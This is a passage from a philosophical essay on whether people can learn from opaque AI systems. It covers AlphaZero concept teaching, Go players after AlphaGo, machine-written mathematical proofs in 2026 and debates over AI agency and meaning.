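When nobody can label what a network responds to, it may be a concept that people already have but haven't recognized in the network. The modular addition network, for example, used rotations, but its weights did not look like trigonometry until researchers found the right way to describe them.

People might sometimes have to learn a new concept. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that continues to adjust its categories after training, until its results often differ from the original labels. It may have become better than doctors at finding cancer, in which case doctors need no new concept. But "cancer" might be a confused category that lumps together different conditions, and the detector might have found a medically sounder one. Doctors could learn to use the new category, much as researchers have tried to teach people concepts from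 game-playing systems. The detector might also have drifted to a meaningless mixture of blood values. Doctors could not tell which of these had happened from the disagreements with the labels alone, and would have to find out how the patients fared.

It is much harder to show that people could never learn a concept. A full description of the stop-sign property might need a formula with a million terms, which nobody could keep in mind. But if each term were familiar, the obstacle would be the formula's length, a limit that complexity already explains. Fazi's thesis requires a pattern that people could not grasp even in small pieces. No experiment described here has identified one. Years of failed attempts to learn a concept would not prove that people can't learn it, because they might still succeed with a better teacher.

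People can at least name a property they cannot grasp. Cappelen and Dever call the stop-sign property S, and on Kripke's account having that name lets people talk about the property. On Strevens's account, people still would not grasp S, because they could not recognize instances of it without the network.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it constantly. If a network can be part of someone's mind in the same way, then she has any concepts the network has. She could sort photographs by S whenever she liked, but she still couldn't say what the photographs in each pile had in common.

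## Can people learn from a machine whose workings they cannot follow?

Someone who can sort photographs only with a network's help has learned little from it, so a practical test of whether a machine can teach people is to let them study its choices, then take it away and see whether they do better on new cases. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters and with more than a thousand volunteers. Scientists hope to learn other things from networks, such as how a disease works. Since October 2026, mathematicians have also had hundreds of machine-written proofs to learn from, if they can make sense of them.

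### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that chess players did not have, then tried to teach those ideas to some of the world's best players.

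They started from AlphaZero's own preferences. In each position, they took the continuation that the search chose and one that it rated clearly lower, and recorded the network's activations after each move of both. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each neuron in a layer, such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the list of activations along the chosen line and z⁻ the list along the rejected one. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a layer had three neurons, with activations (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one. Then v = (1, 0, 0) would work, because 3 is more than 1. But (0, 0, −1) would work too, because −2 is more than −4, so the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones to narrow down the candidates. From those that remained, they took the list whose numbers had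 the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero.

Each list represents something that is more present when AlphaZero follows its plan than when it doesn't, and nobody has to guess beforehand what it is. Most of the lists were useless for teaching, and the researchers used two filters to find the useful ones.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, and kept the concept only if that version got better at similar positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with its activations on games between grandmasters. They dropped the concept if patterns from the human games could reproduce it equally well, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. About 17 or 18 candidates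 in every thousand passed both tests.

The remaining concepts were still lists of numbers, so the researchers taught them through chess puzzles. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on Black and allows time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvers that span the whole board, and add that any such label oversimplifies it.

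Four grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied puzzles on the same concepts together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new ones. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

These gains are based on very few puzzles. Schut and colleagues gave each player 36 to 48, which is 12 to 16 in each of the three stages if the puzzles were split evenly. The gain of 6 percentage points would then mean one more puzzle solved out of 16, and the gain of 42 points would mean five more out of 12.

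The researchers also describe no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. After seeing AlphaZero decline several obvious attacks, a player may also learn to distrust such attacks, which helps in solving puzzles but is not the concept the researchers wanted to teach. To help separate these explanations, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated concepts before taking the same final test.

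If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so even though no one could say exactly what the concepts are. That could still count as grasping them by Strevens's standard, which requires only that people recognize instances. The concepts also may not be very foreign. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with human principles about when to use them.

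### Go players before and after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Players made clearly better moves after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

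Watching AlphaGo does not seem to have been enough to improve people's play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed expert play, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of Go players' moves stayed fairly stable until a free program like AlphaGo came out in 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off at a gain of about two points within two years, with younger players improving more than older ones. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had already been public for some time when the free program came out, but the new program let players ask about positions of their own choosing.

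Professional Go players could have improved during those years for many other reasons. The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from South Korea, where some players had no access to the programs during their military service. According to the same review, these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

What the players learned is less clear. Shin and colleagues used a program's estimates to measure quality, so a player who memorized the moves a program rates highest would score well without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that the share of human moves matching those of such a program has risen steeply since 2017. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where memorizing also helps most.

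Players probably do more than copy the programs. Shin and colleagues also found that players now depart from established moves more often, and that their new moves have tended to be better since these programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites the same work for a marked rise in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. But even a move that no person had played before may have come from a program the player consulted before the game. To rule this out, researchers would have to test players on positions they could not have prepared.

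### An experiment with a control group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that avoids several of these problems. Its 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a diagram of linked nodes, where each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. They could reach the best links only by taking losses early. People tend to avoid losses, so few were likely to discover this. A learning program discovered it in less than five minutes by practicing on a thousand diagrams.

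The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were machines. Everyone in later generations saw the scores of several players from the generation before, picked one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then played on their own. They knew that some of those players might be machines but not which ones. Every diagram was new, so memorizing moves didn't help.

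In the groups without machines, only one participant out of 600 found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 groups that had started with machines, people in every generation used the strategy, including the last, whose members had never seen a machine play. The strategy died out in the other six. In each generation of these 15 groups, about 30 to 50 percent of the players wrote that one should deliberately accept losses, so many could explain what they had learned as well as apply it.

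This is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine that they would hardly ever have found by themselves, and pass it on, without having to look inside the program. But the strategy fits into one sentence, which any participant could have understood before the experiment began. The chess concepts are closer to the harder case, where people can't easily put what they learn into words, and the evidence for that case is much thinner.

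### Making up words for machine concepts

The grandmasters managed without names for what they learned because they are exceptionally good at learning from examples. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people or machines lack. (Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.) The paper compares the problem to communication between people who divide up the world differently. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

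Researchers have taught a language model new words by adding each one to the model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In their trials, one invented word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim took this further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They asked a model to explain an invented word in ordinary English, then gave it the explanation instead of the word and checked whether its behavior stayed the same. This tests the model's account of itself, and the earlier example of 36 + 59 showed that such accounts need testing. Some synonyms the model offered looked unrelated to a human reader but affected the model in much the same way as the invented word.

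These trials mostly tested the easier direction, in which researchers teach the machine a word for something people already understand, here answer length and variety. People did not have to learn a word for a concept they lacked in any of the trials. A next test could teach some players an invented name for one of AlphaZero's concepts along with the puzzles, and give others only the puzzles. If the players who learned the name did no better, it would be about as useful as the letter S was for the stop-sign property.

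### Sullivan on what a model can teach about the world

In chess, Go and the reward diagrams, researchers can count points or wins to see whether people have learned something useful. Scientists who use a model to study the world have no such score, and they also need some reason to think that what they find in the model is true of the world.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real phenomenon, limits scientists' understanding more than the model's opacity does. Scientists often ignore how a program carries out its calculations, just as an accountant doesn't need to know how a calculator multiplies.

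One of her examples is a model whose workings anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a checkerboard and moved any counter that had too few neighbors of its own kind. Even when the rule allowed every counter to stay in a local minority, the board soon separated into blocks. The model shows only how segregation could arise. Finding out whether segregation in Chicago arose this way requires evidence from outside the model about why people moved, where banks would lend and what landlords did.

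Sullivan finds the same difference between two uses of deep networks. In 2017, Esteva and colleagues trained a network on about 129,000 photographs of skin conditions, and it recognized skin cancers about as well as the dermatologists they tested. Doctors already have much evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with whether it is malignant. Sullivan concludes that the network can help them understand skin cancer even though nobody can follow its calculations.

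The other network, from a study by Wang and Kosinski, analyzed photographs from a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, it identified the gay man 81 percent of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. Sullivan says the evidence for the link is missing here, so the network can at most suggest a possibility. Both networks are opaque, so opacity can't explain why people can learn more from one than from the other.

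Later work supported her doubts about the second case. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans in 2018 and found that answers to a few yes-or-no questions on topics such as makeup and glasses predicted sexual orientation nearly as well as the network did. The network may have relied on how people present themselves in photographs rather than on their bone structure.

### The reply from Räz and Beisbart

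Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding, in which it is enough to learn something more about a phenomenon. People can do that with a network they do not understand. But scientists usually want to explain why things happen. They have to grasp an explanation to do that, and a network they understand poorly won't give them one.

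A dermatologist who uses the skin cancer network learns that an ordinary photograph contains enough information to tell many cancers from harmless moles. That is worth knowing, though she knew much of it already. She does not learn what makes a particular mole look dangerous, because for that she would have to find out what in the photograph the network responded to. Learning why cancers look that way would take biology that isn't in the photographs.

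Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about explanation. Sullivan has a partial answer, because the survey of 8,000 people explained a good deal about the dating-site photographs without anyone examining the network's inner workings. But the researchers had to guess what the network might be responding to and test that guess, which helped them understand the network a little better. People can hardly collect evidence for a link without some idea of what it connects.

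AlphaFold2 is a program that predicts protein shapes. Biologists have checked its predictions against many shapes found by experiment, so the link between its outputs and real proteins is strong. Nobody has comparable evidence that its internal steps correspond to the way a protein folds. Sullivan could fairly call this link uncertainty too, but nobody can look for that evidence without first finding out what the steps are, so in this case opacity is the obstacle to removing the uncertainty. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a discovery that has not yet given people any new intuitions, unlike the programs that play Go and chess.

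### Proofs that nobody can take in

A mathematical proof doesn't need experimental evidence to connect it to its subject, because the conclusion follows from the steps. If a computer produces a proof and writes out every step, nothing in it is hidden, but it may still be far too long for anyone to take in.

Mathematicians first had to face this question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to well over a thousand special cases, which a computer checked in about 1,200 hours and nobody has checked by hand.

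In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko named three things that people expect of a proof. It should convince mathematicians, be expressible in a formal system, and be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and take it in as a whole. Appel and Haken's proof was convincing, and most people assumed that someone could formalize it, but it was not surveyable. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem have changed what they mean by "proof". They now allow a proof to include something like an experiment, since their belief in a crucial step depends on the result of running a machine.

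Tymoczko illustrates this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is so brilliant that the others come to accept his word for results too long to write down, and eventually "Simon says" becomes a normal step in a Martian proof. He thinks citing a computer has the same form as "Simon says." The difference is that people on Earth have good reasons to trust the computer, but those reasons come from engineering and physics, not mathematics.

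Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, mathematicians in 1976 got a new way of checking proofs and kept the same concept of proof. His reply works well for the question of whether the theorem is true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof-checking program verified from beginning to end, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their own software.

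But the checked version of the proof was no easier to take in. The mathematician William Thurston said in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Mathematicians wanted to know *why* four colors are enough, and they could not learn that from the proof. In 1997 another team reduced the number of special cases to 633, still far too many for a person to hold in mind.

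Steven Strogatz, also a mathematician, expected this to become normal. In his essay *The End of Insight* (2006), he worried that people at the frontiers of mathematics would increasingly find out what is true without understanding why, and that the same would happen in other sciences. He feared that mathematics would become a spectator sport, and that a new authoritarianism would arise in which people accept scientific explanations they cannot follow.

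### The machine-written proofs of 2026

Strogatz's worry became practical in early August 2026, when OpenAI published its Astra model's solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. The company supplied formal proofs of all ten in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anyone who leaves a gap in a Lean proof has to mark it with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten proofs contained the word.

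The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that an internal system had proved that they can. The company released both a readable paper and a Lean proof.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42 percent of the results (about 156), and readers have only the papers for the rest.

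Some mathematicians admired the results. One result proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done this would get a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with "no questions asked". Others were angry. More than two dozen Fields medalists had already signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

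Many of the complaints were that the papers were hard to read. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz has worked toward a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that she told him the released proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics, with much that made no sense and many unexplained references to earlier research. He is fairly sure the result is correct because a Lean proof exists. He also says that, as far as he can tell, hardly any of the 372 results had a proof that any human understood.

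He wrote this one day after the release, when nobody could have studied much of it. But length and haste may not be the only problems. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

### What Lean checks, and what had been confirmed

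Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 papers and withdrew three others on October 7, within a day of their release, because a sign error in one argument affected two related papers. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Lean catches errors like a wrong sign, so there is good reason to be more careful with results that have no formal proof.

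A Lean proof can still mislead people if it proves the wrong statement. Some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are declared to be natural numbers. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem into an easier one, and Lean will accept a proof of the easier one. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. This is much less work than checking the proofs, because a statement may take up a page or two while its proof takes up hundreds, but someone who knows the field has to do it.

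The Lean proof may also prove the right statement by a different route from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found this in the Navier–Stokes case. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the proof that people can read and try to learn from is not the one that the computer checked.

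No one seems to have independently confirmed the October 6 results by the end of the month. When mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on October 29, many criticized AI companies for publishing papers that people could barely follow. By then, OpenAI had also said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

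People may still come to understand these proofs. Mathematicians often need years to digest a difficult human proof, and they usually end up with a shorter one. Machine proofs can be useful in the same way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has already led to further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but further work is the right thing to look for, since a mathematician who has learned something from a proof can use the idea on another problem. This may not always happen, as the known proofs of the four-color theorem still need a computer after half a century.

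Another of the late-October results will test both kinds of checking. OpenAI says it has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how much time any program needs to solve certain logic problems, and it has published a Lean proof. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* names Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, among the leaders of a group that will verify and explain the proof. Because the proof is in Lean, they may be able to verify it fairly quickly by checking that the code states the hypothesis correctly. They will still have to work out why the hypothesis is false before they can explain it.

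## Does AI show that older philosophical concepts are inadequate?

People can also learn something from a machine, even if it makes no discovery, when their usual words for minds and tools turn out not to fit it. Zoologists learned from the platypus in this way. In 1884 a zoologist confirmed that the platypus, which feeds its young on milk, lays eggs. Zoologists kept calling it a mammal and gave up the idea that all mammals bear live young.

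The philosopher Tobias Rees, who has worked alongside engineers at Google, thinks AI calls for a much bigger revision. He believes it undermines most of the vocabulary people in the West have used to describe themselves for almost 400 years.

### A vocabulary built on a division

In *Non-Human Words*, Rees (2022) discusses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He traces the vocabulary used to discuss it back to the 1630s, when René Descartes argued that language separates people from everything else. Descartes wrote that a parrot can pronounce words but can't show that it thinks what it is saying, while deaf people who cannot speak usually invent their own signs. Descartes concluded that animals have no reason at all and run like clocks.

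Rees extended the argument beyond language in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a 2025 interview with *Noema* editor Nathan Gardels. He says philosophers introduced concepts such as agency, creativity, knowledge and understanding between the 17th and 19th centuries to describe what people have and machines lack. Current AI systems learn and use language, but engineers built them and they are not alive, so they fit neither side of that division between people and machines. If the concepts depend on the division and the division fails, people have to remake the concepts.

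This history is oversimplified. Aristotle wrote at length about knowledge and politics some two thousand years before Descartes. Thomas Hobbes, whom Rees names beside Descartes as a founder of the modern view, called reasoning "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting, which machines can do. The division was never universal, though many people still take it for granted.

### Agency without life

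Agency, the capacity to act, is the concept Rees works out most fully. He says people used to think an agent had to be alive and have an inner life, meaning a sense of self or consciousness. Machines met neither condition, so people considered them tools. Rees compares a tool to a violin, which is only wood and strings until someone plays it well.

Early AI programs, such as expert systems, were still tools in this sense, because they failed when a situation fell outside their rules. A deep learning system can handle situations nobody prepared it for. Rees thinks this gives it room to make decisions, which no earlier machine had. Yet the system isn't alive, and he does not think it has consciousness as people have understood it so far. He concludes that agency requires neither life nor an inner life, and he suggests asking whether the same is true of intelligence, creativity and language.

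He is wrong to add that such systems are no longer deterministic. They still follow rules, although nobody wrote those rules. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because software picks at random among likely words.

An AI system that seems to act as an agent without having an inner life doesn't by itself show that the older concept of an agent is inadequate. Someone who thinks that agents must by definition have an inner life can say that the system only behaves like one. Zoologists could likewise have excluded the platypus from the mammals because it lays eggs. They kept it because it shares so many other traits with mammals that the category is more useful if it includes the platypus.

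Rees needs a reason of that kind, and an example provides one. Suppose a program is booking a woman's trip to Lisbon. If the flight is full, it tries the train, and if the train is full, it tries the day before. The description "It is trying to get her to Lisbon by Friday" predicts all of this in a few words, which a list of the program's weights would not do.

### How old is the idea of meaning?

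The linguist Emily Bender denies that language models have language in the full sense. She holds that meaning is a relation between form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language. Because language models receive only form, she argues, they have no way to learn meaning.

Rees replies with a history in three stages. For Plato, Aristotle and most medieval authors, language was a divine gift that gave people access to the true order of things. For Descartes and Hobbes, it was a human tool for naming and ordering things. After 1900, in the work of Ernst Cassirer, it became the means by which people invent meaning in a world that has none. Rees places Bender's concept in this last stage, which makes it little more than a century old.

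But a concept's age does not show whether it is right. The germ theory of disease is not much older than Bender's concept. Rees's alternative comes from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who described language as a system of signs with rules that do not depend on who is speaking. Saussure worked at about the same time as Cassirer, so if being recent counted against Bender's concept, it would count against Rees's alternative too.

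Rees's better argument treats GPT-3 as an experiment. Engineers built a machine that learns how words relate, and it turned out to write well. This is strong evidence against Descartes, who took the ability to put words together as proof of reason, but it doesn't count against Bender, who accepts that the output looks fluent and denies only that the model means anything by it.

### The Greek words for inner life

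Rees thinks AI could change people's idea of themselves as deeply as writing did. He draws on the classicist Bruno Snell, who found no general word for the mind in Homer. *Thymos* was something like a passion that overcomes a person, *noos* originally meant awareness through the senses, and *psyche* mostly meant breath. A vocabulary for inner experience came later, and Sappho's poems are among the first examples. Jack Goody, Eric Havelock and Walter Ong connected the change with writing, which made new kinds of analysis possible and encouraged the use of abstract nouns. Rees infers that the Greeks constructed the mind rather than discovered it, and could have constructed it differently.

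But people can have an experience without having a general word for it. In the *Iliad*, Odysseus is alone among the Trojans, debates with his *thymos* whether to run, and stays. Most readers would call that thinking something over. The later words may have helped the Greeks describe such experiences and pay more attention to them. This claim is smaller than Rees's but still important.

Rees also suggests how AI might have a similar effect. A system that runs only on a woman's own devices could read her emails, notes and messages, show her habits of thought that neither she nor her friends had noticed, and then help her change those habits. But he insists that AI "cannot be smart for me". It can give her information and even take part in her thinking, but she can live by an insight only if she has it herself.

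The same is true of a teacher or a friend, so this does not distinguish machines from people. It also depends on the idea of a private thinking self, which is part of the vocabulary Rees expects AI to transform. He seems unable to do without this idea even when describing the transformation.

### What a human likeness might hide

Benjamin Bratton, who leads the research program Antikythera, worries about people who want AI to resemble them. In a 2023 talk he asked whether it makes sense to align machine intelligence with human "wishes and self-image". Alan Turing had proposed that a machine would count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in written conversation. Bratton complains that people have since come to treat this as the only test of intelligence rather than one possible test, so they don't consider a machine intelligent unless it thinks the way they imagine they do.

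He would rather compare AI with the telescope, which mattered most because it changed people's idea of their place in the universe. He therefore wants developers to fit AI to what is wise in human culture, and people to revise their culture in light of what AI reveals.

Bratton takes the term "epistemic overhang" from three researchers in his program, Darren Zhu, Will Freudenheim and Imran Sekalala. It refers to AI's ability to find or reveal things that are hard for human science to model and absorb. AlphaFold2's predicted protein shapes are a fair example, since biologists can use them but nobody can yet explain the folding. The machine-written proofs of 2026 would be another, if they turn out to be correct.

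It is hard to know which of a system's outputs reveal anything. Anyone who revised their ideas about faces to match the dating-site network before the survey on makeup and glasses came out would probably have made a mistake. People have reason to adjust to what a system reveals only after they have checked it, and Bratton says little about how to check it.

Bratton accepts alignment as a way of making AI work as people intend, and his warning is mainly against treating it as a long-term ideal. Developers can make a system honest with its users without making it resemble them.

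### A bad fit may show only that a word is vague

Perhaps AI systems are just borderline agents, in which case philosophers have learned only that the word "agent" is vague. People still use vague words such as "bald", even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

Unlike a balding man, who is partway along a single scale, a language model uses language fluently, as only humans once could, but is not alive at all. It resembles the platypus, which lays real eggs and gives real milk. When features that always occurred together no longer do, people have to decide which of them a word requires, and they can't do that by drawing a sharper line on a scale. Rees can fairly say that AI forces such decisions.

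Zoologists classified the platypus as a mammal by dropping one requirement and keeping the existing word. Rees says AI leads people into a terrain for which they have no words, yet he describes it as one where things have agency and intelligence without life or consciousness. His description makes sense only because each of those words still has a meaning independent of the others.

### Philosophers had already separated mind from life

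Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, such as how it arises from perception and leads to action. On this view, a machine could have beliefs, whatever it is made of. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a related view called interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed in the 1970s. It says that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behavior well.

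A falling apple fails this test because gravity predicts its behavior better than "it wants to reach the ground" does. The program that books trips might pass. The test doesn't require life or conscious experience, and in 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to apply such words even to thermostats.

When Rees says that "we" used to tie agency to being alive and having an inner life, he leaves out half a century of philosophy. He partly admits this by crediting connectionists such as David Rumelhart with a concept of intelligence that does not depend on what a thing is made of.

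Rees could reply that functionalists were mostly arguing about imaginary machines, and that the concepts most people live by are not the ones in philosophy journals. Ordinary thinking can change long after philosophers have prepared for the change. Rees notes that in April 2023 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article on whether intelligence needs a body, a question he thinks only an obscure journal would have printed until recently.

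That argument gives good reason to think something important is happening but little reason to think people lack the words for it, because functionalists deal with new kinds of systems by applying "belief" and "desire" more widely.

### Minds or libraries?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject Rees's starting point. They argue that a large model is primarily a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. Writing and print did this too, and markets and bureaucracies also reorganize such information. A price, for example, sums up many facts about production that a buyer never needs to know. A large model produces similar summaries of human text and pictures, and like a price, it leaves much out.

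On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think people find it easier to imagine large impersonal systems as characters, which is why people also talk about what "the market" wants. Shalizi (2025), one of those colleagues, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

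Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes that some of a model's internal abstractions may match no human concept, much as Fazi believes.

Lederman and Mahowald give both the best defense of this position and the best reply to it. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the person who wrote the original was referring to him. They argue that even a new sentence from a language model can get its meaning in the same way, because its words come from human text and the model learned from that text how to combine them intelligibly.

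Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the committee behind the Reign of Terror and was executed, evidently meaning Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name could not have got its reference from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, that is evidence that the model has intentions.

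The evidence is modest. Many philosophers reject interpretationism, and the user's intention may be enough to explain what the name refers to, since the user had asked for such a name. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would still refer to Robespierre if the same prompt had come up by chance, but a defender of the library view could deny this.

A simpler reply is that not every system learns from human culture. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it can't be a summary of them. Developers also train language models by trial and error, for instance by rewarding them for code that passes its tests, and a model may learn things this way that nobody has written down. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but they deny that large models will become agents just by getting larger.

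Part of this dispute is about the word "agent". Farrell and colleagues expect an intelligent agent to revise its model of the world as evidence comes in and to set itself new goals. Rees himself says that deep learning systems cannot revise what they have learned once training ends. The two sides could agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

Farrell and colleagues say that large models have no conception of truth, but Rees credits the models with a "nascent sense of truth", arguing that true statements follow a consistent pattern while every error is different. However, people repeat popular misconceptions in nearly the same words, so a model that had learned only which statements fit the usual pattern would accept them too.

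### How much of the vocabulary has to change?

Rees's comparison with writing does not require AI systems to be minds. Nobody thinks writing is a mind, but if Goody, Havelock and Ong are right, it changed how the Greeks described their own minds. AI systems might do the same for us, even if they are only libraries that answer questions. Nobody can test yet whether they will, since the Greek vocabulary for the mind developed over centuries.

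His claim about agency doesn't have to wait, provided he gives up the idea that people have no words for what they see. People have used "agent" in at least three senses: something that adjusts its actions to reach a goal, something that has goals of its own, and something that has experiences. It seldom mattered which sense someone meant when the main examples were people and animals, but it matters for the program that books trips. An engineer who wants to stop the program from overspending needs to know how it pursues a goal. A court deciding whether to blame the program or the company that sells it would have to ask whose goal that was. And many philosophers would say that nobody can be cruel to the program unless it has experiences.

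## Can an AI system do philosophy, and could people judge the result?

Working out which sense of "agent" a court needs is a job for philosophers. Rees expects people to do this kind of work, but an AI system might do some of it. Someone would then have to judge how well it did, which is harder than in chess, where a program wins or loses, or in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof. Nobody has a similar test for claims about whether people have free will.

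### Imitating a philosopher

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early experiment that tested only whether a machine could sound like a philosopher. The researchers further trained GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers behind interpretationism. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

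The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out Dennett's own answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 20 percent of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to succeed about 80 percent of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance.

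The result was striking because GPT-3 is weak by today's standards, but it concerns only style and familiar opinions. Participants did not have to judge whether an answer was true or well argued. A model trained on Dennett's books can also repeat his conclusions without being able to defend them against a new objection.

### An article and a competition

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. Goldstein says he worked with Claude as a "heavy-handed supervisor" works with a PhD student. The article is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guiding it, but it doesn't show whether Claude would have chosen a thesis worth defending or noticed the errors that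 Goldstein fixed.

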